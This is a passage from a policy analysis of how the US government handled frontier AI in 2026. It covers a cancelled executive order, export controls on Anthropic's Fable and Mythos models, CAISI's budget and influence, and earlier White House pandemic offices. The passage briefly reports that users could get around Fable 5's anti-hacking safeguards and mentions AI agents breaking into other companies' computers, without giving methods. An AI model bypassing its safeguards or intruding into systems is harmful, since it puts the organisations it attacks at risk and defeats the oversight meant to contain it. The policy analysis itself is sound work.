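On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning without telling the staff. He reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review of new models could turn into a licensing system and slow American companies down.

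The officials who drafted the order had tried to prevent this. Earlier that week, Cairncross and two others had briefed Sacks, who told them he could live with the order, according to a Washington Post account in Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard*. The Post also reported last-minute calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, though Musk denied stopping the order (The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation", so the calls may have succeeded mainly because he agreed with the callers.

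Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that gave the government up to 30 days with a model before its release, down from 90 in the draft. Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when some officials wanted it to be compulsory, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). His only formal role by then was on a presidential advisory council.

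The staff who had worked on the order still got much of what they wanted. The final text kept the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws and the classified tests of models' hacking abilities. One call from a trusted outsider could delay and weaken the policy, but the ordinary process produced most of it.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to release it, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

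Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that users could get around the safeguards. The administration had asked Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, for feedback. By Friday morning the warning had reached the top of the White House. Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross met to discuss it, with Bessent joining remotely from Houston (Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). Senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. The company said that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official blamed the export controls that followed on Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the warning (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

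Jassy's warning took about a day to reach the president's closest aides. That is encouragingly fast, but Jassy runs one of the world's largest companies, and few people who discover a dangerous flaw have that kind of position. Axios reported that Amazon's contact was Bessent, who did not oversee AI testing. A junior engineer at CAISI with the same finding would have had to persuade the centre's director, and probably the commerce secretary, before it reached those aides.

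The officials at the meeting also needed someone with the legal power to act. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Fable and Mythos, including access for foreign citizens inside the United States. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used this power over emerging technologies. Others doubted that the power covered models customers use over the internet. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

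Some in the administration had reportedly thought Lutnick was out of favour. Signing the letter made him important again, and within a week he was discussing access to advanced models at the G7 summit and standing beside Trump at a press conference. Bessent and Wiles later pressed his department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Lutnick allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*.

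An official with legal power can also hold up a decision the president has already made. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in November that Lutnick had stalled limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China even though, according to their sources, Trump had approved action three times. An AI coordinator could persuade the president to stop a model and still have to wait for a cabinet secretary to sign the order.

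### Why CAISI's tests counted for little

The administration also delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in that decision and in the controls on Anthropic. It described the Anthropic decision as a struggle among people Trump listened to, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Politico's list of officials who weighed in on Mythos included Lutnick, his export-control chief and three White House aides, but nobody from CAISI. Chris Fall, who then led CAISI, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

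One reason is that nobody had to wait for CAISI's results before acting. Officials may also have had reason to doubt the government's tests. If CAISI had helped approve Fable before its release, a bypass that surfaced two days later would not have increased their confidence in CAISI.

The centre was also losing a dispute over who should test models. In June, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control over testing, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. Congress had created ONCD to settle such disputes between agencies, but ONCD was itself a party to this one.

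In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to a report by The Information, relayed by CNA, a White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

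By November, three CAISSI officials were reporting informally to a White House office, and the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The arrangement might get test results to decision-makers sooner, but it would not make anyone act on them. The officials could also lose their access if their new bosses fell out of favour.

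### Cairncross's removal

On 19 November the administration announced that Cairncross was leaving. Replacing him was one of Stephen Miller's first tasks as chief of staff. A person familiar with the change told reporters that Trump supported it because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job (Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*). The next day, Trump said he had not thought Cairncross was good enough (Mediafax, *„Nu era suficient de bun”*). Other sources called the departure amicable (IBTimes UK, *Trump Replaces Cyber Chief as Stephen Miller Reportedly Pushes Him Out*).

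Outages at airlines, banks and government agencies had put the administration under pressure, so Cairncross might have lost the job under any chief of staff. Still, his standing had depended heavily on Wiles, and he lost the job soon after she left.

In 2018 Bolton could abolish the coordinator's job as soon as its holder left, but by 2026 the law required the office to exist. That year Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, who had run cybersecurity at several large companies, as the next national cyber director. A White House official said she could not serve as acting director before the Senate confirmed her, so Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over temporarily, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton already led the Super Intelligence Force and reported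 to the president, so for now the office has a well-connected head who also has two other demanding jobs.

### The trade representative

Congress can strengthen a White House office over time, as it did with the US trade representative, Frazier's model for the cyber director. Congress created the post in 1962 and later expanded it, and the Carter administration gave it precedence over other officials involved in trade. By the end of the 1970s, Congress had put these changes into law.

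That law calls the representative the president's principal adviser on trade, but the cyber director has a very similar title, so the title probably did not make the difference. Two other provisions look more important. The first gives the representative "primary responsibility" for developing trade policy and coordinating how the government carries it out, which gives the office a strong argument when the State Department disagrees. The second makes the representative the country's chief trade negotiator, so foreign governments have to deal with this person, and a president who wants a trade agreement needs the negotiator's help. The cyber director has no comparable task. CISA defends civilian networks, the FBI investigates attacks and the NSA tests models, and all of this work can continue without the director.

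The comparison between the trade representative and ONCD has limits. Frazier writes only that the law "theoretically" made a more consistent trade policy possible. Costello and Montgomery include the trade representative among officials whose influence still depends on the president's confidence. Carter strengthened the office before Congress completed the law, so the law partly recorded influence the representative already had. The process took almost two decades, whereas ONCD was only five years old when Mythos appeared.

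### Location, law, expertise and trust

Comparing the people involved helps to separate the possible explanations.

| Who | In the White House? | Legal role | Technical expertise | Close to the leader or top aides? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inglis and Coker | Yes | President's cyber adviser | Yes | Less than the NSC team | Struggled for influence |
| Neuberger | Yes | None of her own | Yes | Yes | Won quick agreement |
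| Cairncross | Yes | President's cyber adviser | No | Yes, especially to Wiles | Led the Mythos response, then lost ground to Bessent |
| Bessent | No | Runs the Treasury | No | Yes | Gained a leading role in AI security |
| Sacks, after leaving | No | None | No | Yes | Helped stop one order and weaken the next |
| Lutnick | No | Controls exports | No | It varied | Took two models off the market |
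| CAISI's testers | No | None | Yes | No | Had little influence |

Personal trust is the explanation that best fits these cases. People whom the president or his closest aides trusted got a hearing wherever they worked, and experts without that trust often did not. But much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials who were taking sides, and it covers only two presidents. Trump is unusually willing to change a policy after a phone call, so personal access may matter less under a president who follows a stricter process.

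Working in the White House helps, but less than supporters of a central office might hope. Cairncross attended the meeting about Fable, but CAISI did not. However, Bessent joined the same meeting remotely while traveling and had more influence over policy that spring.

How much a law helps an office gain access to the leader depends on what the law provides. A title such as principal adviser did little for Inglis or Coker. The power to sign an export order brought Lutnick back into the discussion even though his relations with the White House had been poor. An office is harder to leave out when it has a power the president needs in a crisis, even if the president does not much like the person running it.

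Expertise seems to matter more for keeping influence than for gaining it. Cairncross got his assignment without expertise, but the lack of it gave Bessent an opening and later became the stated reason for Cairncross's removal. An AI coordinator would probably have the same problem, since someone who cannot judge a warning from engineers will soon have to rely on officials who can.

### Proposed reforms to ONCD

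Giving the director "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy, as Frazier proposes, might have settled the argument between Cairncross and Bessent, but it would not have prevented Sacks from calling the president. Frazier also wants the president to fund more technical experts in the office and Congress to let the office check agencies' cyber rules for conflicts. More experts would address officials' most common complaint in 2026, but they would help only if the director listened to them.

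Montgomery and Fixler (2025) think the office already has a mandate to prepare the country for a severe cyberattack, and urge it to keep correcting the government's plans as it learns from experience. Doing so would need no new law. It would also give the director a reason to meet regularly with other agencies before an emergency, which could make them quicker to call the director when one happens.

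Costello and Montgomery recommended in 2021 that the president define the director's powers through executive orders, including a revision of the 2016 directive on cyber incidents. A president could use such a revision to put the director in charge of the Cyber Response Group, as the commission intended. The director would then lead the first discussion of a major cyber incident, whether or not the director and the chief of staff were friends. The change would stay in place unless a later president chose to reverse it.

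Frazier and Rozenshtein want Congress to provide a more stable process for decisions about frontier models. One way would be to require a technical assessment with any emergency order, or soon after if the danger is too urgent to wait for one. CAISI's testers would then have had to explain to Lutnick how serious the Fable bypass was, and he would have had to read their findings, though he could still have disagreed.

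## Where its money, staff and legal powers come from

A technical assessment can inform an emergency order only if the government employs people who can write the assessment quickly. CAISI, the obvious office for this work, received $10 million from Congress in fiscal year 2026. An office's place in government largely determines whom it must persuade to get more money, whose staff it can borrow and which powers it can use.

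An office gets its legal powers and its money separately, so it can have one without the other. CAISI has money but no power over companies. The FRONTIER Act would create an office with wide powers over AI companies without setting aside money to run it.

### From a request to a budget

The US fiscal year begins on 1 October. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, show a request from NIST passing through the Commerce Department and the White House before Congress decides on it. For CAISI the full route looks like this:

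1. CAISI makes its case to NIST, which decides how much of its own request to devote to the centre.
2. NIST sends its request to the commerce secretary's staff, who fit it to the priorities of the department and the administration.
3. The department sends the result to the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, which can raise or cut it.
4. The president sends a budget for the whole government to Congress.
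5. The House and Senate appropriations committees write bills that provide the money. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it.
6. The executive branch reviews NIST's plan for spending what Congress has provided.

Authorisation happens outside this sequence. A subject committee, such as the House Science Committee, can propose a law that establishes an agency, sets its duties and powers, and states how much money it may receive. The law doesn't normally provide the money. Appropriators can give the agency less than the authorised amount, or nothing. They can also fund work that no law specifically authorises, which is how CAISI has kept operating.

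The budget process is slow. In June 2026 NIST was waiting for Congress to settle its 2027 budget and already preparing its request for 2028. If CAISI had decided after the July attack on Hugging Face that it needed more engineers, the ordinary process would have provided the money in October 2027 at the earliest. Congress can act sooner if someone persuades it to add money to a bill already under way.

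### Competing with the parent agency

The president's 2027 budget would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. This was the only programme increase in NIST's request.

NIST's other laboratory programmes would lose about $145 million in total. Basic measurement science, NIST's traditional work, would lose the most, at $52.9 million. Quantum research would lose $29.5 million and biotechnology $20.4 million. Cybersecurity and privacy would lose $4.5 million, even though NIST has to write cybersecurity guidance for AI incidents.

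A NIST director who asks for more money for CAISI has to defend the request to the heads of NIST's shrinking laboratories. The administration's interest in AI protected CAISI in this budget. If that interest faded, a director might reasonably give NIST's older programmes priority over CAISI.

Gates and Szakal report that a House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested and well below the $843.9 million they received in 2026. The president also wanted to end a programme that helps small manufacturers, but the bill would restore $175 million for it. With that laboratory budget, more money for CAISI would still have to come largely from other laboratory programmes.

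In 2026, members of Congress directed about $663 million of NIST's budget to particular projects, many of them outside NIST. That was roughly 66 times what they gave CAISI.

### What CAISI has and what others want for it

| Annual amount | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's appropriation | Provided in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| About $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half of a technology award | Available in 2026 |
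| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | Passed by committee, not yet law |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 | A request to Congress |
| $67–155 million | Estimate for a larger centre by the Federation of American Scientists | A proposal |
| $100 million | The Great American AI Act | A draft that its sponsors later split up |

CAISI was not guaranteed even the $10 million. The statement accompanying the 2026 appropriation, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on CAISI and still meet the $55 million minimum.

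The centre also got money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal agencies to improve their technology. In July 2024 the General Services Administration (GSA) announced a $10 million award for what was then the AI Safety Institute (GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024)). Transformer describes the award as a loan split across two years, and adds half of it to the centre's appropriation to get its figure of about $15 million for 2026.

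Representative Haley Stevens welcomed the award, which she called a one-time grant, but said AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations". She and Obernolte had asked for another $10 million in the previous round of appropriations but did not get it, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. One-time money can buy computers, but a manager who uses it to hire permanent staff needs another source for their salaries when it runs out.

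H.R. 9363, the bill that would write the centre into law, would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he offered an amendment for that amount when the committee debated the bill, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

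Transformer's sources gave a different explanation. A procedural rule stops bills from allocating an agency more than the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling. The ceiling for CAISI was $20 million, and the rule stopped the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Both accounts could be true if Obernolte raised the amendment to make a point, knowing it could not go forward. In either case, the committee approved one-fifth of the amount its leaders had discussed, even though leaders in both parties wanted a larger centre.

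Gates and Szakal put CAISI's total in the presidential request at $28 million instead of $27 million. They seem to have counted the increase in NIST's AI budget from the 2026 appropriation of $56 million. In its formal submission, NIST first adds $0.9 million to that appropriation for inflation and counts the increase from there.

### Why the British institute looks six or eight times larger

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports having more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $82 million to $90 million at recent exchange rates.

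Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding because it compares this sum with about $15 million for CAISI, which includes the technology award. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's because it counts only the $10 million appropriation. In 2025, the Federation of American Scientists put it at roughly one-tenth, using the British institute's initial funding of £100 million rather than its current annual budget.

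The ratio of eight is better for comparing what each country has committed to provide every year, and the ratio of six is better for comparing what the testers could spend in 2026. Even if Congress granted the president's full request, the British institute would have about three times as much as CAISI. A budget of $100 million would give CAISI slightly more than the British institute.

Money does not fully explain the difference between them either. A larger appropriation would not have stopped the White House from removing CAISI's director in April, though it might have left more senior staff to continue the work.

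### What $16 million would buy

The president's request would increase the centre's budget by about $16 million, with about $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign models and $5 million for research and published evaluations. Only about a third of the increase would pay for salaries and benefits in the first year, and much of the rest would go to contractors, equipment and research contracts.

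The 34 new posts include AI researchers, two senior specialists in offensive hacking, and three administrative staff. NIST budgeted salaries of $143,913 or $169,279 for its technical experts. It expected to pay for the equivalent of only 25 full-time people in the first year because hiring would take time.

Those salaries are a problem when AI companies want the same people. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress the centre needed money to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Short stays could bring in experts who would never join the civil service permanently, but they could also leave the centre with fewer people who remember how a company behaved in the last incident.

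NIST promised Congress that, with the funding increase, CAISI would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year by 2029. Without the increase, it would publish four in 2027. But if the administration's ban on publishing lasts, Congress will have no easy way to check whether the extra money produces the promised reports.

### The estimate for a larger centre

The Federation of American Scientists estimated that the enlarged CAISI it proposed would cost $67–155 million a year to run and $155–275 million to set up. It would need 80–150 technical staff.

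Much of the setup cost is for secure computing. To test some dangers properly, the centre would need a company's model weights on its own computers, which would make it a target for foreign spies. The proposal therefore includes a facility that is cut off from outside networks and can resist attacks by other governments. The centre could run less sensitive tests on Energy Department machines.

The $20 million in H.R. 9363 would cover less than a third of the lowest running cost. The centre could still use the money to expand its present work, but Congress should not expect an office with that budget to test every major model, keep engineers on call overnight and investigate incidents at several companies.

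To protect the money, the federation recommended a five-year authorisation and a multi-year appropriation. It also recommended giving the centre its own budget line, so that NIST could not quietly move the money to another laboratory. After three years, Congress's auditors would judge whether the centre's work justified its budget. The estimate dates from 2025, before AI agents began breaking into other companies' computers, so it may understate the cost of incident response.

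### Borrowed staff in the White House

A White House office has its own small budget, so it does not have to compete for money with scientists who measure radiation or test building materials. Much of its capacity comes from detailees, who are employees lent by other agencies. Their home agencies often keep paying their salaries, at least for a time, so a coordinator can assemble a team in weeks without waiting for an appropriation.

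A large department can lend three people without much trouble, but in a centre as small as CAISSI, the three senior officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House could be a substantial part of the leadership. The lending agency can also ask for its employees back, and a detailee who hopes to return may hesitate to criticise the agency that will decide their next promotion.

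The president's budget proposal would keep ONCD's 85 posts despite the $3 million cut, but Cairncross had only about three dozen staff during the Mythos response. Congress cannot make a director fill the posts it funds, so anyone judging whether an AI office is ready for an emergency should count its employees as well as its posts.

### Two bills and one line of text

The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act came from the same two sponsors seven weeks apart, but made very different provisions for the office that would do the work.

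| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How it creates the office | A section establishing CAISI in law | One line in the definitions |
| Authorised funding | $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027–2029 | None |
| Hiring | Could pay technical experts above the normal federal scale | No special powers |
| Fees from companies | Broader powers to charge them | Narrow powers, tied to companies' disclosure statements |

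The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act defines the under secretary for AI security as someone "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules, and would have to use some of that time to find staff and office space.

The commerce secretary could lend the new office people and money from elsewhere in the department, within limits set by Congress. CAISI would be an obvious source, since it already employs people who understand frontier models, but lending them to the new regulator might weaken the government's testing of those models.

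The difference is partly due to how the Great American AI Act was split. H.R. 9363 kept the $20 million and a House Science Committee section to establish the testing centre, while the rules for companies went into the FRONTIER Act. But the two bills would create two offices, and the money in H.R. 9363 is for the testing centre, so passing both would still leave the under secretary without an authorised budget.

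Trahan's November revision would give the office a name and a Senate-confirmed head, but the changes Lau and colleagues describe include no funding. The extra incident reports and audits would add to the office's work, so its budget matters more now than it did in July.

### Power over other agencies' budgets

A coordinator with little money can still be powerful if other agencies need its approval for their budgets. The Office of National Drug Control Policy, a White House office that Congress created in 1988, has this power. Agencies that work on drugs must show its director their drug budgets before sending them to the president's budget office. The director then certifies in writing whether each request is adequate. If it is not, the director says what is missing, and the agency must include the additional amount in its submission.

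The office's director, Barry McCaffrey, used this power in 1997 when he refused to certify the Pentagon's drug budget and asked for $141 million more. The president still decides what to request, and Congress decides what to provide. But the law brings disagreements into the open early, so a department cannot quietly drop its part of a shared plan.

ONCD's power is much weaker because agencies may ignore its director's advice on their cyber budgets. Frazier cites the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's warning that this leaves federal cyber resources "missing, fragmented or duplicative".

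For AI, a certification power could protect the parts of an emergency plan that each department would be tempted to cut, such as CISA's exercises or the Energy Department's secure computers. It would probably work best against a department that had neglected its duties, but it would do less against cuts the president wants. The president's own budget proposes cutting about 867 posts at CISA, so a White House adviser who refused to certify the cut would be opposing the president.

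CAISI would find the power to review other departments' AI budgets hard to use from inside NIST. A centre director two levels below the commerce secretary could tell the Pentagon that its AI budget was inadequate, but the Pentagon would have little reason to listen. Of the possible hosts for a coordinator, the White House has the strongest claim to review other departments' spending.

### Why preparation attracts so little money

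Politicians may underfund preparation because voters do not reward it. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using American data on storms, floods and other natural disasters. They combined county results from the presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending on disaster relief and preparation in each county, then used regression analysis to estimate how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party.

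Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief spending won votes, while preparedness spending had no clear effect. Over the period they studied, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only about $200 million on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage. If they are right, elections encouraged presidents to spend most of the money on relief, even though preparedness spending did more good.

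The study cannot rule out every other explanation, because presidents do not distribute money at random. The $15 estimate also depends on hazards that recur often enough for researchers to measure the damage. Nobody can make a similar calculation for an AI catastrophe that has never happened, so an AI office should not quote the figure as its own expected return.

Later research supports the finding about relief and suggests that voters are more discerning. *Make It Rain?* (Gasper and Reeves, 2011) found that voters punished presidents and governors for weather damage but responded much more strongly to what the politicians did about it. When a president refused a governor's request for disaster aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them.

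Voter gratitude can also last beyond one election. In *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011) found that Germany's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the governing party's vote by about seven percentage points in the affected areas that year. About a quarter of that gain remained in the 2005 election, and none remained by 2009.

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show that even rational voters can discourage spending on preparation when they cannot tell whether it is necessary. A family can see an aid payment after a flood, but it cannot easily judge whether a government needed another flood wall. Judging an AI testing centre would be harder still, particularly when the centre cannot publish its results.

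These studies concern natural disasters, and public worry about AI could make preparation more popular than they suggest. In the week that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Obernolte used it to argue for a larger CAISI. OpenAI later asked policymakers to give the centre more money, Associated Press reported. But in November the centre's allocation was still $10 million a year, despite the attack and the support of the company responsible for it.

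## How White House pandemic offices were opened and emptied

Congress responded to the COVID-19 pandemic in December 2022, nearly three years after it began, by creating the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) to prepare for the next one. In 2024, while OPPR was busy with bird flu, Wasil and colleagues chose it as the model for a proposed AI emergency office. By the end of June 2025, OPPR had no staff. Its history is the closest test of whether a law can protect a White House office that a president does not want.

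### Units that came and went

No law established the earlier pandemic units in the White House. Bill Clinton's NSC had an official for biodefence, which covers both natural outbreaks and biological attacks. George W. Bush's administration eliminated the position, then gradually built a new team after the 2001 anthrax letters. Barack Obama at first split the work between a team on resilience and one on weapons of mass destruction. Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University described this cycle in Government Executive's *Ebola Returns Just as the White House Loses Its Top Biodefense Expert* (2018). Obama also closed a White House health and security office in 2009, according to The Daily Signal's *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office*.

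When Ebola broke out in 2014, the Obama administration had no suitable team to respond, and Ron Klain's job as Ebola czar was temporary. In 2016 the White House set up a permanent unit, the NSC's Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense. In *Health Security Downgraded at the White House*, J. Stephen Morrison (2018) called this an admission that the people handling outbreaks needed more say in security policy and direct access to the highest levels.

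Beth Cameron, who led the directorate, reported to a senior response coordinator and to the national security and homeland security advisers. In her 2020 Washington Post article, *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it*, she compared the directorate to a smoke alarm. Its staff followed outbreaks such as yellow fever in Angola and a deadly bird flu in China, and alerted decision-makers when one began to look unusual.

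The Obama administration also left a guide to handling the early stages of a dangerous outbreak, known informally as the pandemic playbook. It set out steps for detecting cases, buying protective equipment and speaking to the public through one spokesperson. Trump's officials received a briefing on it in 2017, but Politico later reported that they had put it on a shelf and forgotten it, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026).

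The directorate remained intact through the 2017 change of president. Cameron, a civil servant, stayed until March to brief the new advisers. Tim Ziemer, a retired rear admiral who had run the government's malaria programme under Bush and Obama, then took over.

### Two accounts of the 2018 merger

In May 2018, the month he abolished the cyber coordinator's post, John Bolton merged Ziemer's directorate with two others that dealt with arms control and weapons of mass destruction. Ziemer left the White House on the day the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak.

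Most of his team stayed. Two members moved to the unit on weapons of mass destruction and another moved to the unit on international organisations, according to a Washington Post report in the Press Herald. USA Today later rated the claim that Trump had fired the "entire" team partly false, according to KFF's *USA TODAY Fact Checks Claim Trump Fired ‘Entire’ NSC Global Health Unit*.

Tim Morrison, who led the merged directorate from 2018, defended it in *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office* (2020). The NSC staff had grown to nearly 400 people under Obama, and Morrison thought it needed cutting. He argued that experts on natural and deliberate outbreaks worked better together. His team drafted the National Biodefense Strategy of 2018 and an order on modernising flu vaccines, and coordinated American help against Ebola in Congo. National Review's *The Truth About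 the National Security Council’s Pandemic Team* (2020) added that Obama's NSC had closed or absorbed many of its own directorates, including one for the Ebola response.

Former officials objected more to losing a senior person who worked only on pandemics than to losing staff. Inglesby praised Andrea Hall, who took over Ziemer's work, but noted that she also had to worry about North Korea and Iran. Klain predicted in the same article that epidemics would "always take a back seat" to weapons, and that staff would pay more attention to deliberate attacks than to natural diseases.

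The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the people giving them suggest. An unnamed administration official told the Post in 2018, "We lost a little bit of the leadership, but the expertise remains." The strategy Tim Morrison cites shows that the merged team could finish a large project, but it is weaker evidence that the team could have started one, because Congress had demanded the strategy and Ziemer was already overseeing it when he left.

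In November 2019, a bipartisan group of lawmakers and experts called for the NSC to restore its health security leadership. In February 2020, 27 senators asked the White House to appoint a new expert. Joe Biden brought the directorate back by executive order on his first day in office. He did not need the consent of Congress to do so (Jacobson, 2021, *Biden restores White House office for global health security*), and a later president would not need it to close the directorate again.

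### What the 2022 law requires

Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, wrote the bill that created OPPR. The office's director must advise the president, sit on the NSC, coordinate the departments' preparations, oversee drills and see that agencies act on the lessons. Within ten days of the start of a federal response to a serious biological threat, the director must also appoint a liaison to the affected industries. This requirement would transfer easily to AI.

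These duties are firm, but the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* is much looser about the means of carrying them out.

| Subject | What the law provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Director | The president appoints one, without a Senate vote. | It sets no deadline for filling a vacancy. |
| Staff | The director "may" hire up to 25 employees. | It sets no minimum. |
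| Borrowed staff | The director can bring in people from other agencies. | The head of the lending agency has to agree. |
| Information | Agencies have permission to give the director what the job requires. | They have no clear duty to do so. |
| Reports | The director must report to the president and two committees of Congress every two years. | It names no penalty for missing a report. |
| Money | The section provides none. | The office depends on later budgets and on other agencies. |

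Congress later added money to the budget of the Executive Office of the President but did not reserve it for OPPR. Paul Friedrichs, the office's first director, estimated that doing everything in the law would cost about $6.8 million a year. Congress never provided that sum, because it was funding the government through temporary measures that mostly continued existing spending. OPPR therefore borrowed staff whose home agencies kept paying them, according to Goodman's CNN report *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office* (2025).

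### OPPR and bird flu

The White House opened the office in July 2023, almost seven months after the law passed. AABB (2023), an association for blood banks, reported that the office took over the work of the existing COVID-19 and mpox teams and that Friedrichs, a doctor and retired Air Force major general, started on 7 August.

The office was small by government standards, though accounts of its size differ. Goodman gives about 20 people. A former leader of the office, writing in Think Global Health, says more than 20, while NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports a peak of 15 in 2024. Many of the people were on loan, so the figures may depend on who was counted as staff.

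Its biggest test began in March 2024, when bird flu turned up in American dairy cattle. The virus was a problem for farmers, but it could have become a much larger one if it had started spreading easily between people. Friedrichs held calls with the agencies responsible for disease control, farming, medicines, medical research and emergency supplies, at first daily, then three times a week, and then weekly. He told CNN that the calls gave everyone "a shared set of facts" and an explanation of each decision.

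The office also helped arrange milk testing and compensation for dairy farmers. Friedrichs said it spent $2.8 billion on these and other efforts, but most of that must have come through other agencies' budgets. OPPR worked with industry on vaccines and treatments, and its staff wrote a new Playbook for Biological Incident Response, drawing on lessons from earlier outbreaks. This is fairly good evidence that a small White House office can prepare usefully between emergencies, though much of the account comes from the people who ran it.

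### How the office emptied

In April 2024 Trump told Time magazine that he would probably disband OPPR, which he considered expensive and potentially wasteful because pandemics are hard to predict. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, he signed an order that gave its director a seat on the NSC, but he then left the director's job vacant.

The new administration inherited six of OPPR's staff, and the last of them had left by the end of June 2025. Cameron's unit had survived the 2017 change of president better than OPPR survived the 2025 one, even though no law protected Cameron's unit. Friedrichs said he never had a chance to hand over his work. OPPR's playbook went to the NSC.

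In February 2025 much of the press wrongly reported that Gerald Parker, a veterinarian and former commander of an Army laboratory for infectious diseases, would lead OPPR. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* recalled the "palpable relief" among experts. Parker was actually senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response at the NSC, and he never held the OPPR post that Congress had created. NOTUS repeated the mistake in July 2026. The error may have made the vacancy at OPPR less obvious for several months.

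Parker's appointment could have been a reasonable substitute. Raj Panjabi, who had held a similar NSC post under Biden, told CNN that the NSC has a strong process for settling policy and can use a computer system that other offices can't. He thought it was good to have one person in charge. But Parker's small team shrank, and he resigned in July 2025, which left both White House units empty.

They were still vacant in June 2026, during outbreaks of Ebola in central Africa and hantavirus on a cruise ship, according to The Straits Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?*. In early July the administration put Sara Brenner, a former senior official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who was on loan from the health department, in charge of OPPR. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC. Former officials told NOTUS that both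 were well qualified but needed a full staff. The White House replied that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic preparedness together.

KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as OPPR's director on 10 November. ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026) reported that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named her acting head of the FDA on 30 November. Running the FDA is a full-time job, so Brenner will have little time for the pandemic office even if she keeps both posts.

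### Why nobody enforced the law

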